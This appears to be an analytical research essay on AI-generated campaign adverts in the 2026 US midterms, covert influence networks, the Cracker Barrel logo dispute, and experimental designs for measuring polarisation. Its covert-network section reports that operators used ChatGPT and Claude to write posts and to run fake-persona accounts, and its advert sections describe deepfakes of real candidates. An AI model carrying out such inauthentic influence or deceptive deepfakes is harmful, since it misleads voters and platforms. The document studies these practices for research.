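The most careful count of AI campaign adverts in the United States comes from the Wesleyan Media Project (2026), a university research group that tracks political advertising. It published its first total in May and updated the figures in September, in *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), and in October, in *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) gives the details of the October count.

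| Count | Adverts | Spending | From Republican or conservative sponsors | From Democratic or liberal sponsors | Adverts with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 18% | 48% |
| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 11% | 31% |
| 11 October | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 12% | 27% |

The project had found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 elections. After the 2026 vote, Deck (2026) reported a higher total in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* and put the Republican share of adverts at 90%. Deck does not say who calculated the total, but describes it as more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which fits the project's baseline.

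All these totals are minimums. The project's staff followed news reports about AI adverts, searched for adverts with an AI disclaimer and looked for deepfakes. By September they were also checking adverts whose images looked AI-made. This method misses adverts that have a chatbot-written script but real images, and no federal rule requires sponsors to disclose their use of AI. The company AdImpact estimated what each advert cost to run.

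The method also affects the trends in the table. The project's coders had only just started work in May, so some of the later growth comes from more thorough searching. The fall in disclaimers may also be partly due to the method, because starting the search with labelled adverts would inflate their share early on. The list probably contains more deepfakes than a random sample of AI-assisted adverts would, because journalists tend to write about shocking adverts.

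The gap between the parties is probably real. It appears in all three counts, and Greenwood cites a survey of political consultants in which more Republicans than Democrats reported using AI every day.

*Political Candidates Spending An Obscene Amount of Money on AI-Generated Election Slop* (Wilkins, 2026) put AI's share of all midterm advertising at nearly a quarter. The AI adverts that the Wesleyan Media Project identified account for far less. The $137 million spent on them was 4.6% of the $2.98 billion the project recorded for races for Congress and governor by 9 August. Senate advertising alone added almost $1 billion by 11 October, which lowers the share to about 3.5%.

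### What an advert borrows and what it invents

Ken Paxton's video shows James Talarico rewriting Genesis in crayon, an invented scene that uses Talarico's real words. In 2021, when Texas legislators were debating a bill on transgender athletes, Talarico, a Presbyterian seminarian, said that God is non-binary. He was making a theological case for a liberal position, and the video presents such theology as vandalism. The two sides disagree about whether believers may reinterpret scripture to fit modern life, the disagreement Hunter described in 1991.

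An advert against Talarico from the conservative group Citizens for Sanity, which PolitiFact examined, shows an AI version of him in a dress, singing about transgender children. Republican adverts made without AI also raised LGBTQ issues. According to the Wesleyan Media Project, 14% of the party's broadcast adverts in House races up to 2 August mentioned these issues, often transgender girls in school sports.

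EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Political Ads Draw More Than $137 Million Ahead of U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes a video about Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, that includes AI-generated scenes with cards reading "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". The sponsor, The Front Line Action, disclosed that it had used AI. El-Sayed is a Muslim, and the cards rely on a suspicion of Muslims that has been part of American politics since the attacks of 2001. A viewer without that suspicion would have little reason to connect him with the slogans.

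The same pattern appeared in 2024, when Donald Trump and his allies promoted an unfounded story that Haitian migrants in Springfield, Ohio, were stealing and eating pets. Fortune (2024) reported that they also shared AI-generated memes about it. Americans had already been arguing about immigration for decades, and the politicians could have spread the story without AI.

Other adverts don't address any issue. *Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'?* (Shuham, 2026) describes one in which an AI-generated Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio, outstays his welcome at a birthday party and pockets a noisemaker. The message is that Brown has been in politics too long. *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) describes California adverts that showed a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles as Batman and a candidate for governor as a gladiator.

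Adverts that place a candidate next to someone the audience dislikes fall somewhere between these and the Talarico videos. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Republicans used AI to show opponents beside Hillary Clinton or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. One advert in the Republican primary for governor of Maine showed Barack Obama patting a candidate on the back while the candidate held a pile of cash. Such images work as party cues rather than as arguments about abortion or immigration, and they depend on viewers already disliking the person beside the candidate. Any effect on polarisation is more likely to be on feelings than on opinions.

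### The issues in ordinary adverts

The project has not published a breakdown of AI adverts by issue, so nobody can say what share of them concern the culture war. It has published one for all broadcast adverts in congressional races, which shows what campaigns were talking about anyway. These are the shares of advert airings that mentioned each subject between January 2025 and 2 August 2026:

| Subject | Democratic, Senate | Republican, Senate | Democratic, House | Republican, House |
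|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 29% | 38% | 26% | 40% |
| Policing and racial violence | 31% | 36% | 25% | 24% |
| Cost of living | 28% | 10% | 36% | 19% |
| Taxes | 17% | 27% | 18% | 32% |
| Abortion | 5% | 2% | 15% | 3% |

Immigration was prominent in both parties' adverts without AI. The parties framed shared subjects differently. On policing, Democrats often accused immigration officers of overreach, while Republicans promised to support the police and accused opponents of wanting to defund them.

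Abortion had almost disappeared from Republican adverts and was much rarer than in the previous two elections. Campaigns had turned to other subjects, although Americans still disagreed about abortion.

By October, cost of living and taxes were the leading issues in federal races. Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, had suggested in August that the emphasis might change once candidates no longer needed to win a party's nomination. The change also fits Noy and Rao's argument that candidates turn to economics when they need voters from the other side.

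### Did the adverts change any votes?

Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won in Texas. He won even though his side paid for only 27% of the race's advertising in the two weeks to 11 October. Republicans, who had sponsored most of the AI adverts, lost heavily across the country. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

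These results make a large effect in the Republicans' favour unlikely, but they are a poor test of anything smaller. The president was unpopular, and midterm voters usually punish the president's party. Talarico might have won by more if nobody had made the videos. The adverts could also have made Republicans despise Democrats more without changing any votes, and election results would not show that.

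Researchers at New York University's Center on Technology Policy, whose work EconoTimes summarises, distinguish deceptive deepfakes from obviously artificial material, which they call "political slopaganda". They found no good evidence on whether slopaganda changes election outcomes, and suggest it may be more useful to campaigns for mobilising supporters and raising money. That would favour content that stirs up people who already agree. They list greater partisan hostility as a possible risk, but have not measured it.

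Voters worry more about deepfakes influencing other people than about being influenced themselves. In a September survey of 1,568 likely voters by a foundation linked to political consultants, 66% were very concerned that deepfakes could change how others voted, and 33% were very concerned about their own vote. Almost all (95%) said a campaign should not create a video of an opponent saying something they never said. A campaign that makes one therefore risks a backlash, though its own supporters may forgive it.

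Spending is also a poor guide to how many people saw a particular video. A group opposing El-Sayed reported spending $92,187.50 in September, in a state where Senate advertising cost almost $50 million over the next reported fortnight. The filing does not show which advert the money paid for. Paxton's own campaign spent only about $90,000 on advertising between mid-June and 9 August. Videos like theirs get much of their audience free, from people who share them and journalists who report on them, so a widely seen video may not show up in the spending totals at all.

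### Covert accounts on both sides

Unlike most campaign adverts, inauthentic networks do not name a sponsor, and their operators may care more about keeping an argument going than about who wins it. The best-known case predates today's AI. From 2014 the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, paid people to pose as Americans online, using some accounts to support Black Lives Matter and others to defend the police.

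In May 2016 one of the agency's Facebook pages, Heart of Texas, called a protest against "Islamization" outside an Islamic centre in Houston. Another, United Muslims of America, called a rally in support of the centre at the same place and time. People came to both and shouted at each other across the street. Promoting the two events cost about $200, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee, which described the episode in 2017. The operators arranged the confrontation, but they needed Texans who already felt strongly enough to turn up.

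The *volume* of such a campaign (how much it posts) is easy to confuse with its *reach* (how many people see the posts) and its *effect* (what changes because they saw them). Facebook estimated that the agency's posts may have reached 126 million people on its platform. That figure, which alarmed many Americans, counted anyone who might have had a single post in their feed over two years.

The finding that the agency's Twitter accounts had no detectable effect on opinions comes from a 2023 article by Gregory Eady and colleagues in *Nature Communications*. They surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users more than once during 2016 and could see which accounts each followed. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent could have seen about four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. Strong Republicans were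 exposed to about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats and independents were. People with more exposure did not become measurably more polarised or vote differently.

The study covered one platform, and a sample of that size could miss a small effect or one confined to a few people, such as those who went to the Houston protests. But Christopher Bail and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2020 with a separate sample of 1,239 Twitter users from late 2017. Most of the people who interacted with the Russian accounts already had strong partisan views, which fits Simon and Altay's argument about demand.

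### What AI changed for covert networks

AI companies can observe some of these operations directly because the operators type their requests into the companies' models. In August 2024, OpenAI banned accounts belonging to an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to write articles and social media posts, some of them about the American presidential election. The articles appeared on websites posing as progressive and conservative news outlets. Some of the operation's X accounts posed as progressives and others as conservatives. Some posts repeated existing arguments because the operators had asked ChatGPT to rewrite other users' comments.

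OpenAI found that most of the posts got few or no likes, shares or comments. It rates operations on the Breakout Scale, devised earlier by Ben Nimmo, who now investigates such operations for the company. The scale runs from 1, for posts that stay within one community on one platform, to 6, for operations that provoke a policy response or violence. The Iranian operation scored a low 2 because it had appeared in several places but real people had not picked up its content.

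In June 2025, OpenAI described a Chinese operation that generated posts supporting both sides of divisive subjects in American politics, along with profile pictures for the supposed Americans who wrote them. Nimmo said at the time that such operations had not generally won more engagement by using AI.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that a commercial operator had used Anthropic's Claude models to run a covert network of more than 100 fake accounts for clients in several countries. The accounts mostly promoted moderate political views rather than divisive ones, apparently because the clients wanted lasting influence more than attention. The operator used Claude to write comments and choose whether each account should like, share or ignore a post, based on the account's invented personality. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral.

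Americans run covert networks as well. In 2024 researchers at Clemson University identified 686 accounts on X that had used language models to write more than 130,000 posts, mainly replies supporting Trump and other Republican candidates. The researchers compared the accounts to yard signs, which persuade few passers-by but make a candidate look popular. The network was a crude version of the simulated crowd that Schroeder and colleagues fear, and it took its positions from the Republican Party's existing platform.

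These reports are biased because companies and researchers can describe only the operations they catch, which may be the clumsy ones. An operator who runs an open-weight model on private computers never appears in a threat report from OpenAI or Anthropic. AI companies also have a reason to stress how little the misuse of their products achieved.

Morgan Wack and colleagues avoided some of this bias by studying a single propaganda website before and after it adopted AI. The site, DCWeekly, posed as an American news outlet but had ties to Moscow. In a 2025 article in *PNAS Nexus*, they found that it published more and covered a wider range of subjects after the change. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The wider range of subjects is the closest this evidence comes to showing that AI helps operators move beyond a few favourite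 disputes, but the site got most of its extra articles by rewriting other outlets' news.

### Pages that earn money from anger

Some people produce divisive content only to make money. In 2016 journalists at BuzzFeed News traced more than 100 pro-Trump websites to Veles, a town in what is now North Macedonia, where young people were earning advertising revenue from them. They had no stake in American politics and chose a side based on audience size. Some had tried left-wing stories first and found that these attracted fewer readers.

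AI has made the same business easier for people who write English poorly or know little about their audience's country. In 2025, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported on a Sri Lankan marketer who taught others to build Facebook pages for British audiences. The marketer was part of a network that posted AI-made content hostile to immigrants. Facebook pays some page owners based on how their posts perform, so a page that makes older British readers angry can provide a good income in Sri Lanka.

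In November 2025 X began showing the country where each account is based. Users and journalists soon found popular accounts that presented themselves as patriotic Trump supporters but were apparently run from Eastern Europe, Nigeria or South Asia. X shares revenue with some users. The locations are not always reliable, because people travel or disguise their connection. A foreign location also does not show that an account uses AI.

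Commercial pages can reach far more people than the state-backed operations in OpenAI's reports. Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein studied more than 100 Facebook pages that each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. One such image was among the 20 most viewed posts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023, with 40 million views. Most of the images were apolitical, showing things like log cabins and Jesus made of shrimp. Facebook recommended them to people who had never followed the pages.

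A person who is paid per view behaves much like the cable channels in Noy and Rao's study, but can test more subjects at less cost. Someone with a hundred pages could post about a hundred possible grievances and keep whichever ones attract readers. In principle, this could find and activate a dispute that no politician had noticed. But in the cases journalists have described, the subject that attracted readers was already getting heavy attention from newspapers and politicians, as immigration was.

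### The Cracker Barrel logo

The dispute over Cracker Barrel's logo is the strongest candidate for a divide that automated accounts helped to create. On 19 August 2025 the American roadside restaurant chain introduced a plainer logo without its old drawing of a man leaning on a barrel. Conservatives accused the company of abandoning tradition and going "woke". Its share price fell, Trump urged it to go back to the old logo, and on 26 August it did.

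PeakMetrics, a company that monitors online discussion, later estimated that bots or likely bots made 44.5% of the posts about Cracker Barrel on X during the first 24 hours of the row, and 49% of the posts that called for a boycott. Another company, Cyabra, judged that 21% of the accounts it examined were fake. Both estimates can be right, because one counts posts and the other counts accounts, and a bot usually posts more than a person. Both companies sell this kind of analysis to businesses, and outsiders cannot easily check how they decide what a bot is. Neither figure measures how much of the text was AI-generated, since a bot may repost what people write.

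Even an accurate figure for bots' share of posts is a poor measure of their reach. If 4,450 of 10,000 posts came from bots, and bot posts averaged 20 views while human posts averaged 500, bots would account for about 3% of views (89,000 of almost 2.9 million). Their true share of views is unknown. Bots could also have had an indirect effect if their activity made the subject trend on X or led journalists and the company to overestimate how many customers were angry.

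Cracker Barrel told investors in September that visits to its restaurants had fallen by about 8% since its new logo appeared, compared with about 1% earlier in August. But by then people had also heard about the logo from television, Donald Trump Jr. and members of Congress, so the drop cannot be attributed to bots.

Cracker Barrel's logo became a partisan issue only in August 2025, but the dispute that gave it political meaning was older. Conservative activists had organised boycotts of Bud Light and Target in 2023 over their dealings with transgender people and gay pride, and had already criticised Cracker Barrel's diversity policies. The accounts that posted about the logo, human or not, could treat it as another example of the same dispute.

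The new design did not divide the parties much either. Republicans attacked it loudly, with thousands of automated posts behind them, but the Democratic Party wrote from its official X account that it disliked the design too. In Macy and colleagues' experiments, people split because they could see that the other party was leaning the opposite way, whereas here both parties leaned the same way.

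## What evidence could tell amplification from manufacture

Researchers can work out what they would expect to see if content had amplified, activated or manufactured a divide, then look for evidence where those expectations differ. This evidence is indirect, because nobody can rerun August 2025 without the bots to see whether Americans would still have argued about Cracker Barrel's logo.

### What each route predicts

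| Observation | Amplify | Activate | Manufacture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan gap before the content appeared | Already there | Little or none, but people disagree within both parties | None, and few people have a view |
| Effect on people with and without earlier views | People with views become surer, more extreme or more hostile | People with views keep them, but start to vote on them or change party | People without views take their party's side |
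| Sides in repeated trials | Each party takes the same side every time | The same people end up together every time, but perhaps in the other party | Each party can end up on either side |
| After the content is gone | The gap shrinks towards its earlier size | People still disagree, but the issue may matter less to them | The gap closes, unless people have made their new positions their own |
| Who spread it first | Usually ordinary accounts already in the dispute | Usually a politician, campaign group or media outlet in search of an issue | Often an inauthentic network or party source, before ordinary accounts take an interest |

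Repeated trials give the clearest contrast between amplification and manufacture. If the parties could have swapped positions on abortion, as Fiorina suggests, opponents of abortion could have ended up in either party, but they would still have ended up in the same one.

Who spread the content first is the weakest evidence. The Internet Research Agency's pages called for both Houston protests, but the dispute over Islam was much older. Investigators can also misidentify the source. Schroeder and colleagues warn that AI swarms can look spontaneous and that people may mistake real users for bots.

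### Differences that nobody had measured

The hardest problem is that activation looks like manufacture when nobody has measured the underlying difference. Suppose half of each party supports AI tutors in primary schools, mostly without having thought about it. After a month of AI-written posts, support is 65% among Democrats and 35% among Republicans. This 30-point gap would look manufactured even if the posts had only activated an existing difference between the parties.

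But perhaps 65% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans had always trusted education experts, and no pollster had asked. The posts mentioned that experts recommend AI tutors, so everyone who trusted experts came to support the tutors and everyone else came to oppose them. In that case, the posts would have activated a real difference. If the posts had instead said that Democrats support AI tutors and Republicans oppose them, and 65% of each party had followed the party line, the poll results would be identical.

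Researchers can separate these explanations by randomly swapping the party labels, so that some people read that Republicans support AI tutors. The gap stays at +30 if trust in experts explains all of it, and becomes −30 if the labels do. A real result would probably be a mixture, such as a gap of +40 with one set of labels and −10 with the other. In that case, the average, +15, comes from what people already believed, and the labels add or subtract 25.

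Even a complete reversal would show only that people's earlier values did not fix which party took which side. Those values could still have played a part. In one of Macy and colleagues' worlds, the statement about students' character may have made people think about discipline, and in another about kindness, and each idea could appeal to a different party.

Taken far enough, this objection makes manufacture impossible by definition, because two people who react differently to the same message must have differed in some way beforehand. Researchers can avoid this by naming the relevant differences in advance and measuring them before the content appears. They can then call a divide activated only to the extent that those measurements predict who takes which side. If they chose the differences afterwards, they could mistake a chance match for an explanation, since about five of every 100 irrelevant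 traits would be expected to pass the usual test of statistical significance.

### Parallel worlds in which AI agents go first

Macy and colleagues' design could test whether AI accounts can start a partisan divide:

1. Randomly assign people to worlds as before, but add some statements on abortion and immigration for comparison with the obscure ones.
2. In some worlds, have ten AI agents with party labels answer first, with the "Democrats" agreeing and the "Republicans" disagreeing. In others, reverse their answers. In the rest, let people go first.
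3. Leave out the agents' answers, compare the partisan gaps among the people, and question the same people again some weeks later.

The number of worlds matters more than the number of people in each, because everyone in a world is exposed to the same early answers. If the agents had no influence, each world would have an even chance of dividing the way the agents did. With eight worlds, the chance that all of them would do so is 1 in 256, but the chance that six or more would is about 14%. Single runs, like Gaubert and colleagues', are therefore weak evidence about whether agents influence how people divide.

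The researchers would also need to vary the number of agents and the model, because testing only one of each could give a misleading answer. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, agreement was 8% stronger than in an all-human group when agents made up an eighth of the group, but 23% weaker when they made up a third. It recovered when they made up three-quarters. A weaker model disrupted agreement much less.

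This design can show that early AI answers caused a divide. Swapping the agents' sides separates their influence from people's existing leanings. Testing whether AI adds anything beyond speed and low cost would require some worlds in which human confederates gave the same answers. The experiment cannot show whether an operator outside the laboratory would reach people before a politician did.

### Asking people before the argument starts

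Researchers could look for the hidden differences directly with a long panel survey. They would first ask a large sample about general values, such as respect for authority and trust in experts, and about several dozen minor issues, since nobody knows which issues will become political. They would interview the same people every year and, with permission, record the political content those people saw. Once the parties took sides on one of the issues, the researchers could check the early answers for those differences.

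Suppose that issue is AI tutors, with Democrats in favour. If Democrats who opposed the tutors years earlier still oppose them, or have left the party over them, the parties have activated an existing disagreement. If those early opponents are now as likely as other Democrats to favour the tutors, their party's position influenced them much more than their early opinions did. Goren and Chapp's panels began too late to allow this comparison for abortion.

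Frequent interviews would also help to test whether voters move before politicians, as Noy and Rao predict, or after them, as Zaller's theory implies.

A panel cannot easily show that AI content caused the change, because people choose much of what they see. The early interviews could prompt people to form opinions they would not otherwise have had. Participants also drop out. If 80% return for each of five further interviews, only a third remain, so a study that needs 28,000 people at the end would have to start with about 86,000.

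### When access to AI changes for some other reason

Access to AI sometimes varies for reasons unrelated to politics, which creates a natural experiment. In spring 2023, ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority intervened, while Italian speakers in Switzerland could still use it.

To use this episode, a researcher would take four steps:

1. Sort Italian and Swiss social media users into left and right, using posts from well before the ban, to avoid the sorting problem in the Reddit study.
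2. Check that the gap between left and right had been changing at the same rate in both countries.
3. Check that Italians really did use ChatGPT less during the ban, since some could get round it.
4. Compare how the gap changed in each country during the ban and after it ended.

If ChatGPT had been widening the gap between the sides in Italy, that gap should have narrowed relative to Switzerland's during the ban and widened afterwards. The same method would work if a platform introduced AI-made videos in some regions before others, provided users in the first regions were not already angrier or more active.

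Natural experiments can capture effects on whole communities, including how journalists and politicians respond, but those effects may be very small on average. Suppose a change in access to AI affects whether 5% of people use it for politics, and that use widens the partisan gap among them by 4 points. The national gap then changes by only 0.2 points, and a survey would need about 2.8 million people to detect it reliably. Researchers would do better to use posts or voting records, which exist in the millions. They would also have to examine old and new issues separately, because a wider overall gap in political posts fits amplification and manufacture equally well.

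### Taking content away

Removal trials compare people who stop seeing certain content with people who still see it. The largest were part of a project on the 2020 American election in which academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, paid some users $150 to leave one of the platforms for six weeks and a control group $25 to leave for one week. In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues replaced political adverts with other adverts. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing*, showed people less from sources that shared their politics.

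Other researchers have changed feeds without a platform's help. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned people to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, had participants install a browser extension that used an LLM to find hostile and antidemocratic political posts on X, then either moved those posts down the feed or added more of them. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a similar extension to test five alternative feeds, including ones that promoted constructive posts or added reliable news.

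| What changed | Participants | Length | Result for polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People left Facebook or Instagram | 19,857 and 15,585 | Five weeks longer than the control group | No significant effect |
| No political adverts on Facebook or Instagram | 36,906 and 25,925 | Six weeks | No detectable effect |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources on Facebook | 23,377 | About three months | No detectable effect |
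| X's algorithm on or off | 4,965 | Seven weeks | No significant effect on affective polarisation |
| Fewer or more hostile posts on X | 1,256 | One week, after a three-day baseline | Ratings of the other party rose by 2.1 points or fell by 2.5 |
| Alternative feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit | 9,386 | Up to six months | The gap between ratings of the two parties shrank by 1.5 points |

The deactivation trial is relevant to culture wars because its measure of issue polarisation included immigration, policing, racial justice and gender relations. The results rule out effects larger than 0.04 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 30, that would be 1.2 points for each party's supporters, or 2.4 points in the partisan gap.

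Allcott and colleagues found no significant effect of leaving Facebook on affective polarisation, but the result is inconclusive. Their best estimate was a reduction of 0.03 standard deviations, and the true reduction could plausibly be 0.06. That would undo about three years of growth at the average rate since 1978, which is 0.021 standard deviations a year. An earlier trial, before the 2018 midterms, found that leaving Facebook reduced issue polarisation by 0.10 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues suggest that political news was so plentiful in 2020 that leaving one platform made little difference.

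The browser-extension experiments changed which posts people saw instead of removing a whole platform, and they found small effects. Piccardi and colleagues' estimates were also imprecise. Their 2.1-point improvement could plausibly have been as small as 0.2 points or as large as 4.1.

Gauthier and colleagues found a more basic problem with removal trials. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on current issues, by 0.12 standard deviations, but people who switched the other way did not become more liberal. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after it was switched off. If researchers had only switched the algorithm off, they might have concluded that it had no effect on opinions. Likewise, if a divide survives the removal of AI content, the content may never have influenced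 it, or may have created a divide that people now sustain without it.

None of these trials removed AI content specifically. A trial that did would need three groups, each using a browser extension. For the first group, the extension would hide posts that appeared to be AI-made. For the second, it would hide an equal number of human-written posts on the same subjects, and for the third it would hide nothing. Any difference between the first two groups would come from AI's part in making the posts rather than from seeing less politics. Including both new and old issues would help tell manufacture from amplification.

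Such trials are also too short and too small to reproduce a culture war, since partisan divides like the one over abortion can take decades to form. When one person leaves Facebook, their friends, newspapers and representatives still respond to what is on it. Removing an inauthentic network from randomly chosen whole towns or online communities would better approximate a world without it, but usually only the platform could do that.

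### How many people a study needs

Most persuasion studies are designed to detect changes in average opinion. Detecting a change in the partisan gap takes many more people. Suppose opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30, half the participants see the message, and each group is split evenly between Democrats and Republicans. Researchers usually want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. At the usual 5% significance threshold, the effect must then be about 2.8 times its standard error, which measures how much the estimate varies by chance.

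To estimate the average effect, researchers compare two groups of *N*/2 people:

- Standard error = √(30² ÷ (*N*/2) + 30² ÷ (*N*/2)) = 60/√*N*
- For a 2-point effect, 2 = 2.8 × 60/√*N*, so √*N* = 84 and *N* = 7,056

To estimate the change in the gap, they need the average opinion of four groups, because Democrats and Republicans each divide into people who saw the message and people who didn't. Each group has only *N*/4 people, and chance variation in all four averages adds up:

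- Standard error = √(4 × 30² ÷ (*N*/4)) = 120/√*N*
- For a 2-point change, 2 = 2.8 × 120/√*N*, so √*N* = 168 and *N* = 28,224

The standard error is twice as large, so the study needs four times as many people. By the same formula, an experiment with 1,000 people could reliably detect a change in the gap only if it were about 11 points or more. Walter's first experiment was about that size, as were Hruschka and Appel's two experiments combined. Chen and colleagues had 19,145 participants but divided them between two experiments, two issues and seven models. Hackenburg and colleagues had enough participants, but they used a British sample and designed the study to measure average persuasion.

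Asking people's opinions beforehand lets researchers account for where each person started. If opinions before and after have a correlation of 0.8, this cuts the number of participants needed by 64%, to about 10,200. But to tell amplification from manufacture, researchers must also compare the message's effect on new and old issues. If different people answer about each issue and their opinions aren't measured beforehand, researchers would need about 113,000 participants to show that a message widened the gap by 2 points more on a new issue than on an old one. That is four times as many as they would need to detect a 2-point widening on a single issue.

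### Detecting AI text and getting platform data

Even in a large trial, it would be hard to remove the right posts. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 posts are AI-made, and a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of human-written posts. It would flag 40 AI posts and about 48 human ones, so more than half of the posts the extension hid would be human-written. The trial would then underestimate the effect of AI content.

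Even a perfect detector of AI-generated content would not settle what counts as manufacture. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, the lowest level of automation includes using AI to translate or vary a person's messages. A detector might flag the result, but someone who uses AI to translate their own opinion about immigration has not manufactured that opinion.

Researchers also need to know what people saw, and platforms hold most of that information. In the published version of their study, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues describe their extension as a way around the platforms' control over research on feeds. But Stray and colleagues' extension could not change what participants saw in mobile apps. Meta gave the 2020 researchers much better data and could not block their results,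 but such an arrangement depends on the company's consent.

Public data such as likes and shares are a poor substitute for data on what people read. CSMaP's *Political Polarization*, a page of research summaries from New York University, describes an experiment that recorded what people noticed separately from what they responded to. Ideology was about seven times as strongly associated with responses as with attention. Someone who studied only likes and shares would therefore think people's reading was far more one-sided than it was, and might overestimate how much AI content reaches only those who already agree with it.

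X ended researchers' free access to its data in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in 2024. But since October 2025, European Union rules have allowed approved researchers to request internal data from the largest platforms if they are studying risks to society in the EU. The best data on AI content may therefore come from Europe, while most research on culture wars is about the United States.
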